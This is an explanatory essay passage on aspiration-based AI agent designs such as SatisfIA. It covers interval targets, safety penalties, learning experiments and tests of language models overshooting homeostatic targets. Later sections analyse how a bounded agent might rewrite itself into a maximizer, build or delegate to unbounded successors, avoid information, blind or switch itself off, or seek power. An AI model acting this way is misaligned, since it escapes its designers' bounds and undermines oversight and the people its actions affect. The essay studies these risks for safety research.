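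The algorithm can also shrink the range as the task goes on. One schedule for a single measured quantity limits the range for the next step to 90 per cent of its current width when ten steps remain, to half when two remain, and to a single value at the last step. This spreads the agent's freedom evenly over the task. Narrowing the range for later steps also lets the agent give its free choice a higher probability now without leaving the current range.

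### Several measured quantities at once

When a task involves more than one quantity, such as the number of apples and their price, the 2024 algorithm replaces the range with a set of acceptable combinations. Because the agent meets its goal by mixing actions, this set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

The agent never adds the quantities up into one score. The set determines which trade-offs are acceptable, so a large gain in one quantity can't make up for a result outside the set. For example, buying twenty apples very cheaply doesn't satisfy an order for ten.

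With one quantity, the minimizing and maximizing policies mark the limits of what the agent can achieve. With two, the achievable averages form a polygon that may have many corners, and with more quantities the shapes are even harder to handle. Dima and colleagues therefore use a simpler shape inside the real one, a triangle for two quantities and a tetrahedron for three. Each corner is the result of one reference policy, so the agent needs one more reference policy than there are quantities. At each step, the agent picks its free candidate and one counteracting action for each corner. A standard calculation called linear programming then finds the mixture of these actions that gives the free candidate the highest probability while staying inside the acceptable set.

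The computation required grows in proportion to the number of combinations of situation, action and result. It also seems to grow slowly with the number of quantities. To find suitable reference policies, the algorithm tries one policy after another until their results surround the target. In simulations with one to eight quantities, and 1,000 tasks for each number, it needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average for d quantities, so fewer than 17 for eight. The researchers conjecture that this pattern holds generally but have not proved it. A more serious obstacle is that the number of possible situations can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

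The quantities can also be probabilities of events. Designers might require at least a 95 per cent probability that the agent finishes a job and at most a 1 per cent probability that it causes a data breach. The second requirement puts an upper bound directly on the probability of harm, but this works only for harms that the designers have named and that the world model can predict.

### How a satisficer can acquire an upper bound

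A satisficer's aspiration interval runs from a threshold e to the highest achievable value, V<sub>max</sub>. Dima and colleagues show that the 2024 algorithm can give even this agent a real upper bound later in the task.

Suppose an agent must achieve an expected Total of at least 3, and its only action leads to one of two situations with equal probability. In one, the agent can achieve anything from 0 to 10. In the other, it always gets 4. The action's feasibility interval runs from (0 + 4)/2 = 2 to (10 + 4)/2 = 7, and the requirement of at least 3 narrows this to an aspiration interval of 3 to 7.

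When the agent reaches the situation with the wider choice, the algorithm takes the midpoint of the old interval, 5, which is three-fifths of the way from 2 to 7. It moves this midpoint to 6, which is three-fifths of the way from 0 to 10, and keeps the interval's width the same, so the new interval runs from 4 to 8. The agent could achieve 10 here, but its goal no longer allows it to.

The bound appears because the old interval was only four units wide, and the new situation allows a wider range. If the interval were too wide for the new situation, the algorithm would shrink it to fit.

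This also explains why quantilization isn't a special case of the algorithm. Dima and colleagues use the word in the looser sense, so a quantilizer in this example must be able to aim for 10, which the new interval rules out. To reproduce this, the algorithm must rescale the two ends of the interval separately. The lower end, 3, is one-fifth of the way from 2 to 7, so it moves to 2. The upper end was at the top and stays there, at 10. This change works only when the agent has a single measured quantity.

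Designers shouldn't rely on a satisficer acquiring a useful bound in this way. The structure of the task determines where the bound falls, without any judgement about which totals are safe. A one-step task never produces such a bound. If the agent must collect at least 100 stamps and could collect a million, its first interval is almost a million stamps wide, so a bound that appears later could still permit hundreds of thousands.

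### When the agent has to learn its estimates

The planning algorithm needs a world model small enough to work through backwards. In larger tasks, an agent would have to learn its estimates by trial and error. Clément Dumas tried this in his 2023 internship under Heitzig by adapting Q-learning, in which an agent acts, observes its reward, and gradually corrects its estimate of the total reward each action leads to. In most of his experiments, a neural network stored these estimates.

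Dumas used three simple tasks: a repeated bandit task, a boat race on a small grid, and an empty grid with an exit. In the bandit task, the agent chose several times among options that each gave a set reward plus random noise. He scaled the rewards so that a maximizing policy would get 1, and measured how close the agent's average reward came to its target.

At each step, Dumas's simplest agent aimed for a fixed fraction of the way between the lowest and highest estimated values, with no target for the whole task. In the bandit task, the average reward rose in proportion to this fraction. In the boat race, it seemed to rise with the square of the fraction, and the empty grid gave a similar but noisier result. Designers therefore can't tell in advance which fraction will produce the reward they want. In one small example he constructed, a fraction of one half produces a quarter of the maximum.

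He then gave the agent a target for the whole task and compared two ways of updating it. The agent could rescale the target, as in the planning algorithm, or subtract each reward it received. Subtraction can leave a target that the agent can't reach. In another of his examples, the target is 10, but the first reward may be 15, which leaves −5. The average reward in that example is 12.5. But in the experiments, the agent performed better when it relied mostly on subtraction, because its estimates were too inaccurate for rescaling.

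The errors also made the agent overshoot. Early in training on the bandit task, its estimates were far too low, so it began every episode with the maximizing actions, whatever its target was. Later in training, it learned to avoid rewards towards the end of an episode, which brought the average back down.

Maximizing tolerates such errors much better, because a maximizer only needs to rank its actions correctly. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 10, but the agent estimates them at half their value, as 1, 2.5 and 5. A maximizer still picks the action worth 10, as it would with correct estimates. An agent with a target of 5 should pick the action worth 5, but the error makes it act like a maximizer and pick the one worth 10, which it estimates at 5.

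Dumas had some success when he trained the lower and upper estimates separately. After 100,000 training steps on the bandit task and the boat race, the policies behind these estimates had settled, but the estimates were still too low. After a million steps, rescaling worked as well as subtraction. The agent still did poorly on the empty grid, perhaps because the two sets of estimates came from different parts of it. These results show that learning with a target is harder than learning to maximize, but they came early in a two-month project and don't show that it can't work. Dima and colleagues later reported preliminary experiments with a single measured quantity, which suggested that learning was viable.

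### Can language models hold a two-sided target?

Language models don't run the SatisfIA algorithm, but people increasingly use them as agents and could give them a two-sided goal in words. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how well Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini kept a quantity near a target over 100 steps. The tests imitate homeostasis, the way a living body keeps conditions such as temperature within a healthy range.

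At each step, the model chose how much to consume, and consuming more raised the level of a quantity in a simulated body further. Random changes also moved the level up or down. The model received one point for each unit it consumed, but when the level was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the difference. It could not lower the level, so after an overshoot it had to consume nothing and wait.

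Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often controlled both for a while and then drove one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then consumed too much of one resource, whose level ended more than 220 units above its target. In another, it increased its consumption by five units at almost every step, until the level was nearly 11,000 units above a target of 100.

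Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to the behaviour of a runaway maximizer, although the model wasn't maximizing its reward. Near the end of the most extreme run, it gained 325 points for consumption in a single step and lost about 110,000 for exceeding the target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the model may have continued the pattern of its recent actions instead of following the goal. The steady increases of five units fit this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. They also suggest that models may fall back on maximizing when they are uncertain.

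The instructions may have contributed to the problem. They mentioned a penalty-free range around the target, but they told the model to "optimise for the best rewards" and never directly asked it to keep each level inside that range. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could infer a two-sided goal from its rewards, which is harder than following a clear request to stay within bounds. In a separate test, where the models had to balance two growing totals, they did better when the instructions explicitly said that balance was beneficial, but some runs still failed.

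Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each test ten times per model and describe patterns of failure without reporting how often each occurred. Both models are small systems from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what current models would do. They are more useful for deciding how long a test should be, because the run that went wrong after about 40 steps would have passed a 30-step test.

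## Can an agent meet both bounds and still act dangerously?

An agent can keep its expected Total inside the range and still do serious harm. The expected Total is an average, so very high and very low results can cancel out. It also measures only one quantity, and a plan can hurt people without changing that quantity.

### Gambles that average out

In the stamp task with a range from 100 to 150, an upper bound on each plan's expected value excludes both harmful plans. If the range applies only to the average over everything the agent might do, the agent can commit fraud with probability 0.11 and otherwise do nothing, which averages 110 stamps.

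| Policy | Average stamps | Standard deviation | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always order in bulk | 110 | 0 | 0% |
| Fraud with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing | 110 | 313 | 11% |
| Seizure with probability 0.00011, otherwise nothing | 110 | 10,488 | 0.011% |

The standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average. All three policies meet the goal equally well. The second policy is more likely to do harm than a 0.1-quantilizer with no upper bound, which does harm in 10 per cent of runs.

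A bound on each plan's own expected value can also let gambles through, because a plan can itself be a gamble. Suppose breaking into a dealer's computers has an 11 per cent chance of yielding 1,000 stamps and otherwise yields none. The plan's expected value is 110, so it meets both bounds even if the agent never tosses a coin. If the break-in were certain to succeed, its expected value would be 1,000, which exceeds the upper bound.

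*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* describes a climate agent that gambles in the same way, because it might randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. If the ice age were 6 degrees colder than the pre-industrial target and the greenhouse 12 degrees warmer, the agent would choose the ice age with a probability of 2/3. The average temperature would then match the target exactly, even though either outcome would miss it by at least 6 degrees.

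A range doesn't remove this problem, because the algorithm guarantees only that the average falls within it. With SatisfIA's range of zero to two degrees of warming, an agent could choose the ice age with a probability of 61 per cent and extreme warming otherwise, and the average would be an acceptable one degree. The task's other condition, that the world's economic output must not fall, helps more. Both disasters would ruin the economy, so no mixture of them can meet that condition.

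### Harm outside the measured quantity

Suppose an agent has to reduce a dieting client's weight by five kilograms. It could do this by dehydrating the client. This would hit the target every time, so neither bound would exclude the plan. A rule against gambling wouldn't exclude it either.

The upper bound limits harm that grows with the amount produced, but not harm that comes from the method. Printing a million stamps takes paper, presses and workers that other people need, while printing 110 takes almost nothing. When measured and unmeasured things compete for the same resources, a modest target leaves more for the unmeasured ones.

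Designers can measure more things, such as spending as well as apples in the example from *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, a short preview of the SatisfIA project's later work. But this addresses only the problems they think of.

The project's more general answer uses the freedom that a range gives the agent. A randomized policy for the stamp task consists of six probabilities that add up to 1, so five of them can vary independently. Only one point in this five-dimensional space maximizes the score. Policies that average exactly 110 form a four-dimensional slice, and those that average between 100 and 150 form a five-dimensional region. The agent can search that region for a safe policy without missing its goal, if it has some way to recognize one.

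### Limiting how much the Total varies

One way to exclude gambles is to prefer policies whose Total has a small variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Dima and colleagues show how to calculate it backwards from the end of the task. For a single measured quantity,

M(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (δ² + 2δ · V(s′) + M(s′)), summed over all possible next situations s′,

Var(s, a) = M(s, a) − Q(s, a)².

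Here δ is the change in the quantity during the current step, V(s′) is the expected remaining Total from the next situation, and M(s′) is the expected square of that remaining Total. Q(s, a) is the expected Total after taking action a. The first line comes from expanding (δ + R)², where R is the remaining Total. All these values depend on what the agent will do later, so it has to work out its own future behaviour before it can score an action. The main algorithm draws actions one at a time and doesn't work out this future behaviour, but a supplement to the paper describes a version that does.

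The household robot has a target of 2.5 apples. Walking to the market with probability 5/6 and otherwise staying home gives a variance of 1.25, while taking public transport gives a variance of 4.25.

A limit on variance makes extreme results unlikely, even when they come from plans the designers never thought of. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the Total lands at least a distance d from its average is at most Var/d². Suppose the designers allow an average of at most 150 stamps and a standard deviation of at most 20, which means a variance of at most 400. A result of 1,000 stamps or more is then at least 850 above the average, so its probability is at most 400/850², or about one in 1,800. The limit rules out the gamble with an 11 per cent chance of fraud.

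A tight limit on standard deviation can favour the wrong plan. Suppose an honest supplier delivers 120 stamps eleven times out of twelve and none the other time, for an average of 110 and a standard deviation of 33. A thief with control of the warehouse could take exactly 110 stamps every time, with a standard deviation of zero. A limit of 20 would exclude the honest order and allow the theft. Reducing variance often means controlling whatever might go wrong, including other people.

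The same trade-off arises if the designers instead require a probability of success, such as a 90 per cent chance that the Total ends up between 100 and 150. The honest supplier has about a 92 per cent chance of landing in that range, so it meets this requirement but would fail one of 99 per cent. In a discussion under *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Heitzig says his group's goals require a probability of success "sufficiently below 100%", because otherwise meeting the goal would become an optimization problem "through the backdoor". Setting the probability lower removes the pressure to make success ever more certain, but it also permits failures and sets no limit on how bad they can be.

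### Why a one-step measure can mislead

Because the full calculation takes more work, the SatisfIA researchers also considered a cheap substitute, the squared deviation of aspiration:

SDA(s, a) = (E(s, a) − E(s))² / (V<sub>max</sub>(s) − V<sub>min</sub>(s))².

E(s) is the agent's current target, E(s, a) is the target it would have after choosing action a, and the denominator is the squared width of the feasibility interval. The measure is zero when an action leaves the target unchanged. If the agent mixes two actions with different targets, the gap between the targets adds to the variance, so keeping the gap small should help limit the variance.

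For the household robot, minimizing SDA has the opposite effect. Public transport leaves the target at 2.5, so its SDA is 0. Walking changes the target to 3. Its SDA is 0.007, and that of staying home is 0.17. An agent that minimized SDA would therefore take public transport, the option with more than three times the variance. SDA includes the randomness the agent adds by tossing a coin, but not the randomness of the bus service.

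The researchers themselves object to minimizing SDA for two reasons. First, there may be only a few actions that leave the target unchanged, especially near the end of a task, so the agent has little room to choose a safe one. Second, many of them expect some randomness to make an agent safer.

### Fourteen apples in a week

The researchers then tried to penalize extreme actions directly. They defined one penalty for extreme targets and another for extreme steps:

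SEA(s, a) = 4 · (λ − 1/2)²,

SED(s, a) = 4 · (μ − 1/2)².

In the first formula, λ is where the action's target lies within the action's own feasibility interval, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. In the second, μ is where the action's immediate expected change lies between the smallest and largest changes the agent could make in that step. Both penalties are 0 in the middle and 1 at either end.

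The test case is an agent that has a week to end up with fourteen apples. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six. An even pace would be to gain two apples a day, but neither penalty leads the agent to do this.

| What the agent minimizes each day | Apples harvested on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Penalty for extreme targets (SEA) | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Penalty for extreme steps (SED) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |

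If the agent harvests *a* apples on the first day, its feasibility interval runs from *a* − 36 to *a* + 36, centred on *a*. The first penalty is lowest when the centre is closest to fourteen, so the agent harvests as many apples as it can. It works at full speed for two days, picks two more apples on the third, and then has nothing left to do.

The second penalty is lowest when the agent neither harvests nor eats. The agent therefore does nothing for the first four days, since it can still reach fourteen apples in the remaining three. It then has to harvest two apples on the fifth day and six on each of the last two. Both penalties were meant to prevent extreme actions, but each leads to two days of harvesting at the maximum rate.

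The researchers also tried adding the penalties, and report that the agent still harvests six apples on the first day, then four, two and one, and the last apple on one of the remaining days. However, their calculation adds the raw squared distances. If one instead adds the penalties on the 0-to-1 scale that the formulas give, the agent harvests 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 apples on the first five days, then 4 and 5 in either order. This avoids the maximum rate but leaves nine of the fourteen apples to the last two days.

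The researchers attribute the failures mainly to penalties that cover only the next step. An agent that minimized total SED over the whole week would harvest two apples every day, because squaring penalizes one large step more than several small ones.

The penalties also measure extremeness relative to what the agent could do, a weakness that looking ahead wouldn't fix. In the stamp task, the largest possible step is a million stamps, so the middle is 500,000. The bulk order has an SED of 0.9996 and the fraud 0.996. Fraud therefore scores as slightly less extreme than an ordinary purchase, but only because the agent could also seize the factories.

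### Criteria that look ahead

Dima and colleagues propose criteria that take the rest of the task into account. The first, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if something inside it failed. They relate it to fail-safe design and, more loosely, to power-seeking. The calculation again runs backwards:

H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s, a)), summed over the available actions a,

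H(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (H(s′) − log P(s′ | s, a)), summed over all possible next situations s′.

The term −log P(s′ | s, a) is larger for less likely results, and its average is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. H(s) is the highest entropy that any policy could give the rest of the task, and it is zero at the end of the task.

If every action has a certain and distinct result, H(s) is the logarithm of the number of courses of action still open. Suppose one step remains after the stamp collector's first move. If it placed a bulk order, it has three options left, and H is log 3, or about 1.1. If it broke into a factory's computers, it has 1,000 options left, and H is about 6.9. The criterion therefore counts against the break-in even if the agent would go on to take exactly 110 stamps.

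Favouring actions with low disordering potential doesn't help with the fourteen apples, because the agent has the same thirteen choices every day, whatever it did before, so all schedules have the same disordering potential. The criterion can also favour destructive actions that leave few possibilities. For example, an agent that burned down the factory would have less opportunity to cause disorder there afterwards.

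The second criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy π₀, such as one that a system has learned by watching people do similar tasks:

D(s, a) = log(p̂ / π₀(a | s)) + the expected value of D over the remaining steps.

Here π₀(a | s) is the probability of action a under the default policy, and p̂ is a guess at the probability that the agent will take that action. The agent has to guess because it uses D to choose that probability. For a single measured quantity, Dima and colleagues suggest setting p̂ to 1/3. With the human base distribution as the default, D is 1.3 for the bulk order, 3.6 for the fraud and 5.8 for the seizure.

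This criterion offers some protection against harm outside the measured quantity. Dietitians rarely dehydrate their clients, so a plan to do so gets a high value even though the client's weight ends up on target. But a common kind of harm gets a low value, so an agent that learned from careless people could be careless too.

Another proposal from the project is terminal state distance, the expected distance between the world's state at the start of the task and its state at the end. It would penalize burning down a factory, provided the designers' measure of distance includes factories. Dima and colleagues note that if the agent has to learn its environment, the entropy-based criteria would require it to learn the probability of each result, in addition to the highest and lowest achievable Totals.

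### Why the agent shouldn't simply minimize the penalties

The researchers advise against combining these criteria into a single penalty and taking the acceptable action with the lowest value. Their list of criteria will probably leave something out, which would make the combined penalty another incomplete objective. A capable agent that minimized it would look for actions that score well because of what the penalty omits, just as a maximizer does with a stamp count.

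They prefer a soft random selection, in which the agent draws action a with probability

P(a) = exp(−β · L(a)) / Σ exp(−β · L(b)), summed over all candidate actions b.

L(a) is the combined penalty, for example a weighted sum of the criteria. The number β sets how strongly the penalty affects the choice. At β = 0, all candidates are equally likely, and as β grows, the agent comes closer to always taking the one with the lowest penalty. The algorithm then mixes the drawn actions so that the expected Total stays within the range.

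For example, suppose three candidates have penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1, and β is 4.6, which makes the best candidate 100 times as likely as the worst. The agent draws them with probabilities of about 90, 9 and 1 per cent.

To choose β, the researchers suggest fixing the odds between the most and the least likely action, but then discovering a worse action can make other penalised actions more likely. Suppose the odds are 100 to 1 and there are only two actions, with penalties of 0 and 0.1. The agent draws the second about 1 per cent of the time. If it then discovers a third action with a penalty of 1, that action becomes the least likely, β falls to a tenth of its earlier value, and the probability of the second action rises to 38 per cent. A fixed β would avoid this, but designers would have to know how much a given difference in penalty matters.

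They also have to decide how far one criterion may make up for another. A plain sum permits any trade-off, so a plan with penalties of 0.1 and 0.9 is as good as one with 0.5 and 0.5. The researchers mention an alternative from economics:

L = 1 − (Σ b<sub>i</sub> · (1 − L<sub>i</sub>)<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

The L<sub>i</sub> are the separate penalties, the b<sub>i</sub> are weights that add up to 1, and ρ controls the trade-offs. With equal weights and ρ = 1, both plans get a combined penalty of 0.5. With ρ = −1, the uneven plan gets 0.82 and the even one still gets 0.5. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, L approaches the largest of the separate penalties. The agent could also filter in stages, keeping the actions that do well on one criterion, then those that also do well on the next, and finally drawing softly from those that remain.

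### Does this bring the proxy back?

The penalty L is still a proxy, and the agent still favours low values of it, though soft selection changes how hard the agent pursues them. Heitzig makes a similar distinction in *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, where "optimize" means searching for the maximum or minimum of a function and "improve" means doing somewhat better on it. He wants agents that improve on such measures without optimizing them.

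The difference is more than a matter of words, because soft selection limits how much damage a bad penalty can do. If the odds between the most and the least likely candidate are at most 100 to 1, no candidate is more than 100 times as likely as it would be in a uniform draw. By the same reasoning as for Taylor's guarantee, the expected value of any harm is at most 100 times its average over all candidates, even if the penalty is completely wrong. A strict minimizer has no such limit that holds for any number of candidates. (The limit applies to the draw of a single candidate, and the mixing that follows can change the probabilities further.)

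How reassuring this is depends on what a uniform draw would do. Dima and colleagues write that choosing at random among adequate actions can itself be a safety measure, since a random action "is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way". Heitzig, a co-author, has suggested elsewhere that unsafe ways to meet a goal may not be rare enough for uniform random choice to avoid them. He gives this as his reason for wanting explicit safety criteria.

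The stamp task supports his doubt. An agent could mix the bulk order, the fraud and doing nothing in any proportions that average between 100 and 150 stamps. If it picked one of these mixtures uniformly at random, it would commit fraud in about 7 per cent of runs, although fewer than 1 per cent of people would. Many of the mixtures include a fair amount of fraud, because doing nothing the rest of the time brings the average back down.

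Safety criteria help only if they are strong enough to outweigh the number of unsafe options. Suppose there is one harmless candidate and 1,000 harmful ones, and the penalty correctly makes each harmful candidate 100 times less likely to be chosen than the harmless one. The agent still chooses a harmful candidate 91 per cent of the time. To reduce this to 1 per cent, the penalty would have to make each harmful candidate about 100,000 times less likely than the harmless one. With a penalty that strong, the agent nearly always takes the candidate with the lowest penalty, so it depends on the penalty being right almost as much as a strict minimizer does.

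Designers can partly avoid this dilemma by starting from ordinary behaviour. In a comment under *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, a reader summarized the approach as combining policies from a "mostly safe" distribution, rather than those closest to the target, and one of the researchers agreed. The agent could draw actions with probabilities proportional to π₀(a) · exp(−β · L(a)), where π₀ is again the default policy. As with a quantilizer, the 1,000 harmful candidates would then share the small probability that people give to such actions. With odds of 100 to 1 for the penalty, no action would become more than 100 times as likely as under the default policy, compared with 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer.

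## Would an agent with an upper bound keep it, and would it avoid seeking power?

An upper bound or a safety criterion protects people only while the agent still uses it. An agent that can write software may be able to rewrite its own decision rule, or give the task to another program with no upper bound. Armstrong raised this problem for ordinary satisficers in 2011 and returned to it for two-sided goals in 2017.

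### How a satisficer can become a maximizer

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent that needs nine expected paperclips. The agent meets this goal once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. But Armstrong points out that it also has another way to meet the goal, which rests on an inequality:

E[U | an agent exists that maximizes U] ≥ E[U | an agent exists that satisfices U].

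The two agents are otherwise equally capable. The maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score, while the satisficer sometimes makes a different one, so the satisficer can't do better on average. (Armstrong allows one exception, a world in which other agents punish maximizers.) If a satisficer has a strategy that would yield nine paperclips, it can therefore also get nine by turning itself into a maximizer that carries out the strategy. For an agent that can easily edit its own code, rewriting itself may be much simpler than carrying out the strategy.

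Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless designers have very good rules against this trick. The inequality alone doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because it allows the rewrite but doesn't require it. One reader asked why an agent that already expects to reach its threshold would bother to change. The reply was that the rewrite meets the requirement, whereas remaining a satisficer might not, because something still has to make the paperclips.

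Another reader thought delegation was the bigger risk. Even if a satisficer is banned from modifying itself, a simple way for it to reach its threshold is often to build a helper that gathers as many resources as possible. The helper may keep gathering them after the satisficer has what it needs.

### Sally's game show

If acting like a maximizer is the best way to reach the threshold, the agent could presumably do that without rewriting itself. A reader, BruceyB, answered this objection with an example in which the rewrite makes a difference. Sally, a satisficer who needs 9 expected paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses.

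Once Sally has won the toss, 9 paperclips are enough for her, so she accepts them. Her expected result before the toss is therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can reach her threshold only by becoming a maximizer before the show or otherwise committing herself to refuse the first prize. Accepting and refusing with equal probability would give her an expected result of only 8.75.

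Other readers replied that an agent has no need to rewrite itself if it chooses a complete strategy at the start and sticks to it. Such an agent chooses the strategy of refusing. When several strategies reach the threshold, it can still choose among them in its usual way, so it stays closer to a satisficer than a full maximizer would.

An upper bound can rule out becoming a maximizer. Suppose Sally needs an expected result between 8.6 and 8.9. Maximizing would give her 9, which is above the range, so she has to refuse the first prize with a probability between 20 and 80 per cent. But if she still applies the same range after winning the toss, neither prize is acceptable because both are above it. The SatisfIA algorithm avoids this by rescaling the range after each step. After a win, the new range is 9.2 to 9.8, which Sally can meet by tossing a coin to choose between the two prizes, so she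 doesn't need to rewrite her decision rule in advance.

### When building a maximizer breaks the upper bound

In his 2017 post *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", whose expected score must lie between a lower and an upper bound. In general, this agent won't turn itself into a maximizer of the same score, because the maximizer's expected score might be above the upper bound. It won't become a minimizer either, because the minimizer's expected score might be below the lower bound.

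He illustrates this with a simple task. The agent sees two numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and takes one as its score. Always taking the higher number gives an expected score of 2/3, always taking the lower gives 1/3, and choosing at random gives 1/2.

If the range is very narrow and centred on 1/2, choosing at random is acceptable but maximizing is not. Armstrong also considers an agent that takes a number inside the range whenever it can. If it breaks ties at random, its expected score is 1/2, which meets the goal. If it breaks ties by taking the higher number, its expected score is about 2/3, because both numbers usually fall outside such a narrow range.

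If the range is centred on 2/3, the agent has to maximize its expected score or come very close. The upper end of this range is slightly above the highest score the agent can expect, so the upper bound excludes nothing.

The post's third range is centred on 19/48, or about 0.40. To reach that score, Armstrong proposes taking the higher number when both are above 1/2 and choosing at random otherwise. But he uses 1/3 as the average of the higher of two numbers above 1/2, when it is 5/6, so the policy's expected score is actually 25/48, or about 0.52. The agent can still reach an expected score of 19/48 by building a successor that is a maximizer with probability 3/16 and a minimizer with probability 13/16.

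### Successors that still fit the range

In the stamp task, the agent can use the same kind of lottery to build a maximizer instead of gambling on a seizure itself. If it builds one with a probability of 0.011 per cent and otherwise does nothing, it again averages 110 stamps. *Agents that don't become maximisers* acknowledges this weakness. A limit on variance would exclude this lottery too.

Some maximizers stay within the range without any lottery. Armstrong notes that when nothing is uncertain, the agent can turn itself into a maximizer of a new score that is 1 inside the range and 0 outside. With uncertainty, the stamp collector could also build a successor that maximizes the probability of ending up with 100 to 150 stamps. The successor's expected Total would be within the range, but like Bostrom's paperclip maker, it would always gain from more checking. A comment on the 2011 post raises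 the same problem for an agent that must make exactly nine paperclips.

Timing can create another gap in the upper bound. If the Total counts only stamps that arrive by Friday, the agent may build a maximizer that delivers 110 by then and a million the following month. The maximizer is the helper that carries on after the satisficer is satisfied, and the upper bound doesn't apply to anything it does after Friday.

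The upper bound rules out one kind of successor, a maximizer of the same score that the agent expects to succeed within the task. It gives the agent no reason to make sure its successors also have an upper bound.

### Reasons to change the rule or avoid information

An agent with a two-sided goal can also have a reason to change its rule that is unrelated to maximizing. In an example from *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent's expected score must be strictly between 4 and 6. Chance removes one action before the agent chooses. If 5 is available, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it tosses a fair coin to choose between 0 and 10. It expects 5 in every case, so it has no need to change its rule in this example.

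Now suppose the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11. If chance removes the 11, no choice between 0 and 4 gives an expected score above 4, so the agent has no acceptable option left. Before the removal it had one, because choosing at random whatever happens gives 5 on average. The agent therefore has a reason to commit to that policy in advance. SatisfIA's rescaling would remove this reason by lowering the target for the bad case and raising it for the others. A commenter on the post calls the design "highly unstable" and expects such agents to turn into something else very quickly.

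An agent that applies its range to its latest estimate may also prefer not to learn things. Suppose the stamp collector has ordered from a supplier who delivers 120 stamps eleven times out of twelve and otherwise delivers none. It expects 110, which is within the range. If it checks the delivery, it will expect either 120 or 0, and 0 is too low, so it can keep its estimate acceptable by not checking. In the discussion of the 2011 post, one participant considered requiring a satisficer never to let its expected score fall below the threshold. The agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, because it would then receive no information that could lower its estimate.

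According to *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, information can't hurt an agent that can modify itself before receiving it, because the agent can build a successor that ignores it. An agent that can't modify itself may sometimes do better without the information. Rescaling also helps, because bad news lowers the target along with the estimate.

### What the SatisfIA project leaves out

The SatisfIA researchers deal with self-modification mostly by assumption. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* requires designers to write the core decision algorithm by hand, so that it can't emerge from training. It also treats the agent as entirely separate from its environment, which means the agent can't edit its own code by acting on the world. It calls agents that are part of their environment an essential topic for later work.

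Neither assumption prevents delegation. An agent with a fixed algorithm can still start another program if that is one of its available actions. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that an agent might "outsource" maximization or cause it in some other way. They suggest that the rule "do not maximize" would have to become something like "do not cause maximization by other agents", but say this is currently beyond the project's scope.

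A rule against causing maximization would be hard to write. The designers want the agent to place an ordinary bulk order for stamps, but that order goes to a company that tries to maximize its profit, so a strict ban would exclude it. A looser ban would have to distinguish the stamp dealer from a dangerous program, which requires judging how much power the other agent has.

### Why most goals may favour keeping options open

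In 2021 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that satisficers tend to seek power even if they never become maximizers. By power he means, roughly, the ability to bring about many different outcomes. An agent that stays on and gathers resources can bring about many more outcomes than one that has been switched off. If most outcomes require power, then for most of the goals someone might give it, the agent will favour plans that gain or keep power.

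Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a formal version. They illustrate it with a simplified Pac-Man game that has three outcomes: the player dies at once, survives and gets a cherry, or survives and gets an apple. If these are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible goals. The table gives the probability that the player survives under three decision rules. The paper covers the first two rules, and the last column applies the same method to a two-sided range.

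| Value of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Random choice among outcomes worth at least 3 | Only outcomes worth 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The upper bound changes which goals lead to survival, but not how often the player survives on average, because two of the three outcomes require survival and every rule treats death like a fruit of the same value. With the range from 3 to 7, the player dies when death is worth 5. For each such goal, swapping the value of death with that of the cherry or the apple gives two other goals under which the player survives.

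The general theorem uses the same kind of swap. Let A be a set of outcomes that don't require power and B a set of outcomes that do. Suppose B contains n copies of A, meaning roughly that n different swaps of outcomes each turn A into a part of B while leaving the agent's full set of options unchanged. Take any goal and all the goals that result from rearranging its values among the outcomes. At least n times as many of these goals make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A as the reverse.

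This holds for every decision rule that depends only on the expected scores of the options, including maximizing, minimizing, and choosing at random from an acceptable range. The theorem therefore still applies to a satisficer with an upper bound.

### Does the argument assume a random choice?

In a discussion of the SatisfIA project, Heitzig replied to Turner that he had not seen a formal proof that the argument covers every rule based on expected scores. It looked to him like a counting argument that tacitly assumes a policy is chosen uniformly at random from some set. His group recommends explicit safety criteria instead of plain randomization, so he didn't see how the argument applied to its algorithms.

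The 2022 paper contains the proof he was looking for, and its theorem doesn't assume that the agent chooses randomly. The theorem covers maximizers, which normally choose deterministically. It counts the goals an agent might have, and the agent's choice can be deterministic under each one.

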